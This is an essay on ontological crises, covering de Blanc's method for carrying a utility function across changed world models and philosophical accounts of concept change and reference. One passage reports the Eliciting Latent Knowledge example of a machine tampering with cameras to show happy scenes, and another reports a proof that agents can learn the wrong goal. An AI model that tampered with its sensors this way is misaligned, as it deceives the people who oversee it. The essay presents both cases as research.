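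The same is probably true of weights. Two people who both started out confused about warmth could think carefully, revise their views several times, and still reach different conclusions, with one choosing to heat the house and the other to wear a good coat. Neither has to be wrong about heat or about what the word "warmth" means. If they share the house, though, they will still have to agree on how to heat it.

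## Computing a nearest mapping between two models

For the table about warmth, people had to list each candidate's features and decide how much each feature mattered. De Blanc's 2011 paper gives a method that a computer can carry out instead. Given two models of the same world, the computer searches for the translation that makes each model best at predicting what happens in the other, then uses it to carry the old utility function over to the new model. The method works only for tiny models, but these are small enough that one can check every number.

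### A corridor that turns out to be longer

The method applies to *finite-state models*. A model of this kind has a fixed number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensation that depends on that state. Two sorts of table describe the whole model:

- For each action *x* there is a transition matrix *T*<sup>x</sup>. Each column stands for the state the world is in now, and the numbers in it are the probabilities of each possible next state.
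- There is one output matrix *A*. Each column again stands for a state, and the numbers in it are the probabilities of each sensation.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the matrix for moving right, the column for the second location has a 1 in the row for the third location and zeros elsewhere. In *A*, the columns for the second and third locations are identical because the agent sees "neither end" at both. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so its utility function *U* gives the four locations the values 0, 0, 0 and 1.

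Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five locations. Most people would say the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stand one step short of the end.

### What makes a translation good

The agent has to evaluate states of the new model, so it needs a map φ that starts from a new state and leads back to the old ones. A new state may not match any single old state, so φ gives it a probability distribution over all of them. The value of a new state *j* is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

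(*U*∘φ)(*j*) = the sum, over all old states *i*, of φ(*i*, *j*) × *U*(*i*)

If a new state is treated as 70 percent an old state worth 10 and 30 percent an old state worth 0, its value is the weighted average, 7.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labeled the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same apart from the labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart.
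3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do so.

Only the third requirement helps in a crisis, since an agent whose models were isomorphic wouldn't be in one. This requirement relies on the two models being similar, which de Blanc expects because both describe the same reality. That expectation is reasonable for the corridor models, but less reasonable when one model includes ghosts and the other doesn't.

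De Blanc measures how close φ comes to a perfect match using *bisimulation*, which means that each model can simulate the other. This requires a second map, φ<sup>−1</sup>, from old states to new ones, although it needn't be an exact inverse of φ. To predict an action's result in the new model using the old one, the agent translates its current state into the old model with φ, works out what the action would do there, and translates the result back with φ<sup>−1</sup>. In symbols, φ<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ should be close to *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. The same should hold in the other direction. Sensations are the same in both models and don't need translating back, so *A*<sub>0</sub>φ should be close to *A*<sub>1</sub>, and *A*<sub>1</sub>φ<sup>−1</sup> to *A*<sub>0</sub>.

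"Close" means a small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution *q* approximates another, *p*:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = the sum, over all outcomes *i*, of *p*<sub>i</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *q*<sub>i</sub>)

It is zero if the distributions agree. If an outcome is certain and *q* gives it a probability of one quarter, the divergence is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. If *q* gives it no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, one adds up the divergences of the columns. The program then looks for the φ and φ<sup>−1</sup> that make this total as small as possible:

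sum over actions *x* of *D*(*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φ<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ) + *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>0</sub>φ)
+ sum over actions *x* of *D*(*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φ*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>φ<sup>−1</sup>) + *D*(*A*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>1</sub>φ<sup>−1</sup>)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the two sensation terms, so the sizes don't match, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

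The program searches by hill climbing. It starts from random numbers, makes small changes, keeps those that improve the total, and stops when no small change helps.

### The result

De Blanc ran the program ten times and kept the best result. The table shows the φ from that result, and the last row gives the translated utility.

| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 (middle) | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
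|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should stand at the right end, as most people would have said. The map also gives sensible answers for some other goals. If the agent had valued the old locations at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

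The mapping works less well if the agent valued the second location at 10 and the third at −10. The middle location would then be worth 0.503 × 10 − 0.496 × 10, or 0.07, so the agent would hardly care whether it was there. But the agent knows it is in the middle, so the probabilities in φ don't represent uncertainty about its location. It lacks an opinion about how much being in the middle is worth. In a case like this, Arbital favors having a machine ask its programmers over having it average the possible matches.

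De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is fair if one starts in the old model, where the two ends almost always come back to themselves and the two inner locations do so about 85 percent of the time. Starting in the new model, the second and fourth locations come back to themselves with probability 0.715, but the middle one does so with probability only 0.276, compared with 0.2 for a blind guess among the five locations. Each of the middle location's neighbors is a more likely result (0.360 and 0.355).

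Some loss is unavoidable because the five states are mapped through only four, so their probabilities of returning to themselves can't add up to more than 4. Here they add up to about 3.7. The loss doesn't harm an agent that cares only about the right-hand end, but it might harm an agent that has other goals or goes through several changes of model.

The blurring in φ<sup>−1</sup>, which sends the old second location partly to the new second and partly to the middle, comes from the choice of measure. A tidier map would send the old second and third locations to the new second and fourth and never use the middle. But when the agent steps right from the new second location, it arrives in the middle. The tidy map assigns that outcome zero probability, so its divergence is infinite. Even the map the program found assigns it a probability of only 0.283, a penalty of 1.8 bits. Squared error is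 always finite, so it wouldn't rule out the tidy map.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter complained that nothing in the paper justifies using this divergence, which isn't even symmetrical, since *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) and *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) usually differ. The asymmetry seems harmless here, because the total includes both directions of translation and so stays the same if the two models are swapped, along with φ and φ<sup>−1</sup>. The complaint about justification is stronger, as the tidy map shows. Another commenter thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was premature, or even doomed.

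### Limits of the method

De Blanc lists many things the method can't yet handle. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same and that both models run in steps of the same length. Hill climbing can get stuck at a map that no small change improves but that is much worse than the best one. The agent's new values would then depend partly on the random numbers the search started from.

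Size is also a problem. A world of 30 light switches has about a billion states, and a φ between two models of that size has about 10<sup>18</sup> entries. De Blanc would like a programmer to describe a whole family of models concisely and translate the utility function to all of them before turning the agent on, but this would need a far more efficient search. Arbital describes the general problem as open and states that nobody has even a candidate formula. That is accurate for a model that is an arbitrary computer program, though de Blanc has a candidate for models whose states are laid out in a list.

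The most serious limitation for values is that the total the program minimizes does not include *U*. An agent that wants the right end and an agent that wants the second location get the same φ, although the vagueness about the middle matters only to the second agent. The program finds the best map for prediction, which may not be the best map for carrying over what the agent values.

Other measures of similarity do take goals into account. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) considers the idea that a goal's meaning lies in how it ranks policies, complete plans for what to do in each situation. It also discusses inaccurate models of the world that are still good enough for effective planning. A driver's mental map of a town, for instance, can leave out every bike path because they wouldn't change any route. By this standard the corridor translation is perfect, since moving right at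 every step is the best plan both before and after.

The standard is hard to apply in a real crisis, because the agent doesn't know which plans are good in the new model. *ASPECT* (2026), a paper on transferring a skill from one task to another, counts a map between two tasks as exact only if matching states lead to matching results and earn the same rewards. Both tasks come with rewards, so one can check whether they match. But an agent in a crisis has no rewards for its new model until it uses the map to assign them, and then the rewards will match no matter which map it used.

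Some recent formal work avoids the problem through its assumptions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) keeps the agent's model of the world fixed and lets only its beliefs about the current state change. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) lets the agent revise its model of what causes what, but it makes utility one of the variables in the model and treats it as reasonable to assume that the agent can always observe it. Like an agent maximizing a reward signal, such an agent has no crisis, because it can still observe its utility after its model changes.

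### Keeping the old map

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to search for φ, because its senses and brain already translate the world into its old concepts. When someone is in a hot bath, the molecules act on their skin, nerves fire, and their picture of the world comes to include a hot bath, which they like. These steps lead from the physical world to a value. If *m*(*w*) is the picture that a world *w* produces in the agent, and *V* is the value the agent places on a picture, then the world is worth *V*(*m*(*w*)). This has the same form as *U*∘φ, but nobody has to compute *m*.

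On this view, a discovery in physics lets people describe more exactly how their judgments already depend on the world, and it leaves no value undefined. A man might learn that he cares more about dogs in pain than about fish in pain only because dogs yelp, and decide to change. But he would be improving a procedure that already worked, after the change of ontology was complete.

This is a good answer to the worry that physics makes values meaningless, but a poor guide to action, because *m* can go wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical machine that predicts what cameras will show and looks for plans that lead to good pictures. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. Someone who valued whatever makes the old picture look right would face a similar problem. By that standard,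 the widow could get her husband's visits back by paying a neighbor to rattle the shutter.

Valuing what the picture would show if it were accurate would require someone to decide which physical situations make a picture of a hot bath accurate, which φ was supposed to determine. Also, in some worlds nobody is around to form a picture. Most people think it matters whether animals are suffering on an island that no one will ever visit. To get an answer from *m*, one would have to imagine an observer on the island and choose where she stands and how closely she looks.

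*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) offers a partial repair when the mistake is known. It cites an experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to be grasping a ball, though it was sometimes only in front of the ball. A machine that knew what these people believed could conclude that they like grasping rather than hands in front of balls.

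In their model, a person's ontology is a list of features. To value a course of events, the person multiplies each feature's strength by how much they like that feature, then adds the results. When people give feedback, they use the strengths they believe are present. Suppose someone rates a room with one unit of warmth and one unit of light at 5. The rating fits a liking of 5 for warmth and 0 for light, or the reverse, or 2 and 3. If every room this person has seen seemed as bright as it was warm, the ratings don't determine what a warm, dark room is worth, but rating one warm, dark room would settle it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person has believed to be present.

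The machine can use different features from the person's if a linear translation converts its features into the person's and agrees with what the person believes about each observation. The machine's version must also leave no ambiguity. For example, if the machine counts three isotopes of carbon and the person thinks only of carbon, the translation adds the three counts. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might supply suitable features, but their work is theoretical.

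A machine could also keep the person's ontology and plan with it. *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* considers a machine that has learned a person's ontology and values and picks the plan whose results the person would expect to like best. The machine can search through far more plans than the person could, but it gives up its own better predictions. In the corridor, a machine planning with four locations might take three steps from the left end and stop one step short of its goal. It would reach the goal if its plan were to keep going until it saw the right end. Translating with φ would let the machine use its own predictions. After a discussion in the comments, the author leaned towards a compromise in which the machine plans with the person's concepts and its own predictions, without anyone having to translate its internal model.

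### Learning the concept again

The Arbital commenter would skip translation and have agents reuse the process that first taught them a word. Children learn "hot" from examples, such as baths, stoves and warnings from their parents. A child who later learns about molecules can keep the examples, describe them in the new terms, and look for what the hot things have in common. The commenter expects that this usually happens automatically, as the agent's beliefs about what a word refers to change along with its beliefs about physics. Six months later, the commenter added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently given much the same response.

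Relearning can use information that de Blanc's method ignores. Suppose the corridor agent learned its goal from a trainer who praised it whenever it saw the right-hand wall. If it goes over those lessons again with the five-location model, it will conclude that the goal is the fifth location. If the trainer had instead praised it for being three steps from the left-hand wall, it would conclude that the goal is the fourth, which de Blanc considered a stretch. The two agents have the same old model and the same utility function, so φ is the same for both even though their lessons differ.

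Different concepts can fit the same training. If a lamp always stood at the right end during training, the agent may have learned to go to the right end or to go to the lamp, and nobody will know which until someone moves the lamp. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals favor exactly the same behavior in every training situation, a training process that may produce any capable agent that does well in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. In a new situation, that agent can do very badly by the standard of the intended goal. The agent in the proof already has a correct model of the world, so a better understanding of physics wouldn't help it.

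A comment in *Implications of automated ontology identification* similarly points out that a system that must never wrongly say yes will be safe but will also turn down some things that people want. If the same labeled examples fit two possible situations, and the right answer to a new question is yes in one and no in the other, the system has to say no in both. For example, an agent that learned about carbon before anyone knew about neutrons would have nothing in its labeled data to show whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

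The agent could ask its teachers about such cases, but Arbital warns that the agent may no longer know who they are. If its old model described programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new one contains only quantum fields, it has to find the programmers before it can ask them anything. The commenter doesn't think this is a serious obstacle, since an agent that learned to recognize programmers from its perceptions can do so again.

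Relearning also produces a match even when it shouldn't. If the widow formed her idea of her husband's ghost from the noises at night, and reexamines those noises with a better understanding of the house, she will conclude that the ghost is a loose shutter. A translation by φ has the same defect, because it must match every new state with some mixture of old ones. A very high total would at least indicate that the match is bad.

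### When a later theory must contain the old concept

De Blanc's program finds the best map it can, but a good one may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure, before seeing the new theory, that its old concept will be computable from the new theory's concepts. They assume that both theories make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that the concepts in each theory fully explain how the two parts are connected.

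They answer that the old concept must meet two conditions. *Mediation* means that once you know the concept's value, you can learn nothing more about one part by examining the other. *Redundancy* means that you can work out the concept's value from either part alone. For example, temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. You can work out the temperature from either portion, and once you know it, the details of one portion don't help you predict the details of the other.

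In the proof, the new theory's concepts must capture whatever the two portions have in common, because they fully explain the connection between the portions. You can find the temperature from either portion, so it is part of what they have in common, and the new concepts determine it. The conditions are also necessary, because a new theory could use a complete description of either portion as its concept. The old concept is computable from each description only if you can find it from each portion alone.

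Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the result tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flipping it 1,000 more times. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the second batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin.

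This may help explain why temperature outlived caloric. If two pails of water stand in the same room overnight, a thermometer in either gives the temperature of both. The amount of caloric supposedly in one pail would depend on the pail's size, which can't be learned from the other pail. A concept that fails the test may still survive, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

For an agent, this kind of guarantee is better than a promising result from hill climbing, but it applies in fewer cases. The two corridor models predict different observations after three steps to the right, so the agent would have to find other observations for which their predictions match. Even then, it would know that a formula for the old concept exists without knowing the formula. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a formal account of concepts as ways of describing experience compactly.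 It starts from the observation that concepts often split, merge and change names as explanations improve. A concept with a guarantee should be less prone to these changes.

Wentworth and Lorell also note that for some pairs of observations, no concept meets both conditions, even approximately. This may be true of many things that people value. For example, thoughts that a friend has never shared may leave a trace in only one place, so they can't be read from a second.

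## When one concept has several successors

Suppose the warmth-lovers had always counted chili peppers as warm. They ate them on cold nights for the same reason they lit fires, and they used the same word for both and felt the same fondness for them. Then their scientists report that a fire heats the room, whereas a pepper contains a chemical that triggers the nerve endings that normally respond to heat, so even a refrigerated pepper burns the tongue.

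Yudkowsky mentions this case briefly in the Arbital essay on rescue. Under his default rule, people would keep valuing both, as two kinds of warm thing. But the discovery might also change how they feel, and they might decide that peppers had never really been warm. He says this would require a more complicated rescue, in which it is less obvious what should inherit the value, but he doesn't explain how to carry one out.

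Measuring which successor is nearest to the old concept doesn't help much here, because fire and pepper each come closest to part of what people used to call "warm."

### Newton's mass

Scientific concepts have also divided this way. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), the philosopher Hartry Field discusses what people meant by "heavier than" before Newton. They didn't distinguish an object's mass (its resistance to acceleration) from its weight (the pull of gravity on it). On the Earth's surface, objects with more mass also weigh more, so almost nothing people said could show which of the two they meant.

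A 3-kilogram hammer on the Moon has three times the mass of a 1-kilogram hammer on Earth but weighs only about 4.9 newtons, against 9.8. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the hammer on the Moon is heavier in the old sense. He concludes that the old phrase "sort of stood for" both relations, having more mass and having more weight. If it had stood for nothing, nobody before Newton would ever have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe.

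Field had argued in 1973 that the same thing happened to Newton's own word "mass". Relativity has two quantities that resemble it. *Rest mass*, or proper mass, *m*, is the same however fast a body moves. *Relativistic mass* is *γm*, where

*γ* = 1 ÷ √(1 − *v*² ÷ *c*²)

and *v* is the body's speed and *c* the speed of light. In Field's view, Newton's word partly denoted each quantity and fully denoted neither.

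In relativity, the sentence "momentum is mass times velocity" is true if "mass" means relativistic mass and false if it means rest mass. A body's momentum is *γmv*, where *m* is its rest mass and *v* is its velocity. At 60 percent of the speed of light, *γ* is 1.25, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms and a momentum of 1.25 × *v*. Multiplying its rest mass by its velocity gives only 1 × *v*.

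Newton would have accepted that a body keeps the same mass when it speeds up and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. The first claim is true only of rest mass and the second only of relativistic mass. He had no way to notice the conflict, because at the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometers per second, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion.

Newton also thought that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. According to *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015), this holds for relativistic mass but not for rest mass. *Forces on Fields* (2017) gives the example of a gas, whose rest mass is not the sum of the rest masses of its particles. In the simplest case, two particles, each with a rest mass of 1, move in opposite directions, each at 60 percent of the speed of light. Their relativistic masses add up to 2.5. Their momenta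 cancel, so the pair as a whole is at rest and its rest mass is also 2.5, but the particles' rest masses add up to 2.

Relativistic mass therefore fits two of these three beliefs and rest mass fits one, yet physicists mostly chose rest mass. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) reported that the use of relativistic mass had been declining for about fifteen years. *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (Rivadulla, 2004) argues against Field that "mass" has always referred to the same thing. Rest mass has the same value for every observer, so it belongs to the body itself, as Newton thought mass did.

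This is a good reason for physicists to prefer rest mass, but it is weaker evidence about what Newton's word already meant, since it relies on one of Newton's beliefs and ignores the other two. Physicists also lost very little by choosing rest mass. Relativistic mass is a body's energy divided by *c*², so anyone who needs it can still talk about energy. But someone who drops one successor of a value may have no other reason to care about what they dropped.

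Landig (2014), in *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds*, raises a different difficulty. Partial reference may let too many words count as referring to something, and philosophers have used it to defend even the phlogiston theory as approximately true. Similarly, an agent that accepted every partial match as a successor would hardly ever find that a value had lost its object. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, prefers to build on Philip Kitcher's view that different uses of one word can refer to different things.

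### The several bases of temperature

Heat is the standard example of a simple rescue, but temperature is not the same thing in every system. In a gas, the mean kinetic energy of the molecules gives the temperature. A hot oven with all the air pumped out contains no molecules, yet the space inside still has a temperature because the walls fill it with radiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* adds that temperature is something slightly different in a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, and something different again in a plasma, whose molecules have broken apart.

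Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, objects to the habit of identifying temperature with mean kinetic energy and gives a more general definition. In a system at temperature *T*, the probability of a state with energy *E* is proportional to

exp(−*E* ÷ *kT*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This covers things that don't move around at all. In some crystals, for example, certain electrons behave like tiny magnets that can point with a magnetic field or against it. Pointing against a field of one tesla takes about 1.86 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules more energy. At 1 kelvin, the formula gives about 26 electrons pointing against the field for every 100 pointing with it, and at 2 kelvins about 51. Warming these electrons means turning more of them the wrong way round.

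Unlike the two kinds of mass, these bases of temperature don't compete. If a gas, some radiation and a set of electron magnets can exchange energy, they are in balance when *T* is the same for all of them. Lewis compared this kind of case to a lottery, where the winning number can be 03 one week and 61 the next without contradiction. Temperature can likewise be one thing in a gas and another in a magnet.

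So warmth-lovers who care about what heat does have the same reason to value it in all these forms. But their rule of imagining warmth whenever they imagine particles in motion is too narrow, because anyone who followed it strictly would feel nothing about the inside of the empty oven.

Temperature divides into competing quantities for bodies that move past the observer at close to the speed of light. *T Falls Apart* (Chua, 2023) examines four ways of defining it, based on the heat that an ideal engine exchanges, a thermometer reading, the motion of molecules, and the radiation a body gives off. These definitions agree for a body at rest but not for a fast-moving one, and physicists have variously concluded that a moving body is colder than it would be at rest, hotter, or the same temperature. Einstein wrote in 1953 that no method was compelling enough to make one answer correct and the others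 false.

Chua suggests that physicists could either give up the concept of temperature for moving bodies, as they gave up absolute simultaneity, or accept several temperatures. Norton thinks no other quantity is close enough to temperature to be a rival candidate for the name. That seems right for ordinary objects, and people who value warmth can leave the other cases undecided, because nobody has to heat anything moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

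### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

An agent can't always put off the decision so easily. Consider again a machine whose only goal is to make diamond, and suppose its designers built it before anyone knew about neutrons. It later learns that all carbon nuclei contain six protons, and that most also contain six neutrons but a very few, called carbon-14, contain eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

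The machine could now count any nucleus with six protons as carbon, or it could require six neutrons as well. Its choice will determine whether carbon-14 diamonds are worth making, a question its designers never considered.

Arbital's page on ontology identification compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. People who ask this usually want to know whether they should care about a chimpanzee as much as about a human being, not how to use the word "person". The question arises mainly because minds have parts, and a chimpanzee has some of the parts of a human mind without the others. It can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and lacks recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside other phrases.

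Suppose that scientists have settled all of these facts. One woman thinks that a person is anything that can plan and feel for others, and her brother thinks that a person must also have language. Both definitions include the two of them and exclude rocks. They could study the same brain scans and still disagree. She might tell him that chimpanzees sometimes sit with their dead, but this will move him only if he already thinks that such behavior matters. The same is true of any other fact about what chimpanzees are made of or what they can do. He needs a view about which facts matter before he can use them to decide how much to care.

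The facts still matter. If he already believes that suffering matters wherever it occurs, and learns that chimpanzees suffer, he has a reason to care about them. He can also test his definition against his other values. Requiring language would exclude newborn babies, and most people would rather drop the requirement than exclude them.

Arbital calls the two cases exactly analogous, but the machine has no such test. It values only diamond, so it has no other commitments that could count against one definition of carbon.

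### Dividing the value

An agent in this position can value every successor, choose one, divide the value among them, or leave the matter open until it has to choose.

Yudkowsky's default is to value every successor, which works well for temperature. The default is ambiguous when something can fall under one successor but not the others. Suppose the brother and sister agree that "person" has two successors, "can plan and feel for others" and "can do that and also has language". A human adult falls under both, and a chimpanzee only under the first. If falling under either is enough for full value, a chimpanzee counts as much as a human. But if each successor carries the full old value and the values add up, a human counts twice as much as a chimpanzee. Adding also doubles the value of humans relative to music or old forests, although nothing about humans has changed.

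Dividing the value avoids this doubling. The agent gives a share *w* to the first successor and the remaining 1 − *w* to the second. A human, who falls under both, still counts for 1, and a chimpanzee counts for *w*. Setting *w* to 0 is the same as choosing the successor that requires language, and setting it to 1 is the same as choosing the one that doesn't.

Suppose a donor can pay for one of three vaccination programs against a disease that kills both humans and chimpanzees. The table shows how many human adults and chimpanzees each program would save, and what it is worth for three values of *w*.

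| Program | Humans saved | Chimpanzees saved | *w* = 1 | *w* = ½ | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forest | 6 | 9 | 15 | 10.5 | 6 |
| River | 11 | 1 | 12 | 11.5 | 11 |

A donor who gives full value to anything that falls under either successor should fund the forest program. A donor who chooses the successor that requires language, or who divides the value equally between the two, should fund the river program. If *w* is the share of the value given to the successor that doesn't require language, the forest program is worth 6 + 9*w* and the river program 11 + *w*, so the forest program is better only if *w* is more than 5/8. If the donor instead counts the full value under each successor and adds the two totals, the river program is better by 23 to 21.

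Even without deciding on *w*, the donor can rule out the city program, because the river program is better for every value of *w* from 0 to 1. This is like Field's treatment of "heavier than", on which a statement is definitely true if it is true on both readings. A donor who is sure only that *w* is less than a half can also rule out the forest. But a donor who has no idea what *w* should be still has to choose between the forest and the river. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because the disease keeps spreading, and saving nobody is the worst outcome on any reading.

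The diamond-making machine would lose less by waiting. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14, so the machine could use ordinary carbon for a very long time while it asked its designers about carbon-14. It could store the carbon-14 until they answered, though much of it would decay if they took thousands of years.

The best method depends on why the agent valued the old thing. A host who served peppers so that guests would feel a glow can go on valuing both peppers and fires. A host who wanted to keep guests from freezing should choose fires, because peppers never prevented freezing. Dividing the value makes more sense when the agent had several reasons and each successor satisfies only some of them, but the agent may reject the trade-offs this implies. At *w* = ½, for instance, saving three chimpanzees is better than saving one human. No single weight can express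 the view that chimpanzees matter but that saving any number of them is never better than saving one human.

The chance that a concept will be divided again is also a reason not to settle the weights earlier than necessary. Newton divided "heavier than", Einstein divided "mass", and Field expects that future physicists may find distinctions that today's physicists miss. Someone who fixes a weight for chimpanzees now because chimpanzees feel empathy may learn in ten years that empathy is really two abilities and that chimpanzees have only one.

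## Asking whether the old word still refers

An agent might hope to avoid weighing reasons or dividing values by simply asking whether the old word refers to anything in the new account of the world. If "heat" has always referred to molecular motion, the warmth-lovers valued molecular motion before they had heard of molecules, so they have no value to transfer. If "ghost" refers to nothing, the widow's value has lost its object.

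To use this test, the agent has to know what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another. Philosophers have two main theories about this, which tend to conflict on the very words that a discovery has put in doubt.

### Gödel, Schmidt and water

According to the *descriptive theory of reference*, a word refers to whatever best fits the description its users attach to it. If nothing fits well enough, the word refers to nothing. Lewis's method for finding out what pain is relies on this theory.

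*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) recounts the best-known objection to the descriptive theory, which comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Many people know only one thing about the mathematician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really proved it, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Schmidt then fits the description these people attach to the name "Gödel", so on the descriptive theory they are talking about Schmidt when they use it. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong, because they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

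According to the *causal-historical theory of reference*, which Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, someone introduces a word for a particular thing, and the word then passes from speaker to speaker. It continues to refer to that thing as long as such a chain connects each use to it, even if everything people believe about the thing is false. The chain can also start with a description. Kitcher (1978), in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, gives the example of Neptune, the name that the astronomers Adams and Leverrier gave to whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Someone who has never heard of Uranus can still use the name to talk about Neptune.

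Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, applied the idea to kinds of substance. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, Oscar, a man on Earth, and his exact double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and feelings about what each called "water", and no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam held that Oscar's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. Since nothing in their heads differed, the difference in reference had to come from the liquid each had been drinking.

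If Putnam is right, the chemists who later analyzed water learned more about something people had been referring to all along, and people who already valued water didn't need to transfer that value to H₂O. This seems sensible for water, and also for magnets, which medieval scholars misunderstood badly. The scholars couldn't have been mistaken about magnets unless they were referring to them, a point made in a remark that Reinikainen (2024) quotes in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*.

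### Whether anyone has ever believed anything

Most people think it is wrong to lie, and lying involves trying to make somebody believe something false. If there are no beliefs, then nobody has ever told a lie, and the value people place on honesty doesn't apply to anything. Whether there are beliefs may depend on how the word "belief" refers.

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argues that our everyday understanding of the mind is a theory. People explain one another's behavior with rough laws, such as that anyone who fears something wants it not to happen, and that anyone who hopes something is true is pleased to discover that it is. Churchland thinks these laws give "belief" and "desire" their meaning, just as the laws of physics give physical terms theirs.

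He also thinks the theory may be radically false. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how people catch a ball on the run. It treats learning as storing and manipulating beliefs, but babies have to learn how to do that. People once thought the wind and the sea could be angry, and had to stop applying the theory to them. People have hardly improved the theory since Sophocles. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience fit together well, but everyday psychology has no obvious place among them.

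Churchland grants that these failures don't yet show that the theory is false. The gaps are weaker evidence than the lack of fit with neuroscience, because a theory of the tides isn't false just because it leaves earthquakes unexplained. His conclusion in 1981 was only that people should take seriously the possibility that beliefs and desires don't exist. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out the steps that would take someone the rest of the way:

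1. Everyday psychology is a theory, and "belief" is one of its central terms.
2. The theory is false and radically misleading.
3. A theory's terms refer to things that have most of the properties the theory gives them, so the central terms of a radically misleading theory refer to nothing.
4. Therefore "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
6. Therefore there are no beliefs.

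The philosopher William Lycan accepts the first step and thinks the second could well be true. But the third step is a version of the descriptive theory, and Lycan prefers Putnam's. He expects that "belief" will turn out to refer to some kind of inner state that carries information, because states of that kind are at the other end of the causal chain. Such states may have only a few of the properties that people usually give to beliefs. On Lycan's view, psychologists who discovered this would have shown that people were wrong about their beliefs, which they could not have been if they had none. (Both sides also need the fifth step, and Bishop and Stich doubt that either has earned it.)

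Someone who accepted Churchland's conclusion and someone who accepted Lycan's could agree about every neuron in the brain. The first would still say that nobody has ever lied, while the second would say that people lie all the time and have only now learned what a lie does to its victim.

One can also save beliefs while keeping the descriptive theory, by shortening the description. *Functionalists* think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in causing behavior and other mental states, no matter what it consists of. Churchland replies that alchemists could have saved their theory in the same way. They thought that metals shine and melt because a spirit called mercury inhabits them. When chemists found no spirits, a stubborn alchemist could have answered that "ensouled by mercury" had only ever meant being disposed to shine, to melt when heated, and so on, and that alchemy was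 therefore basically right.

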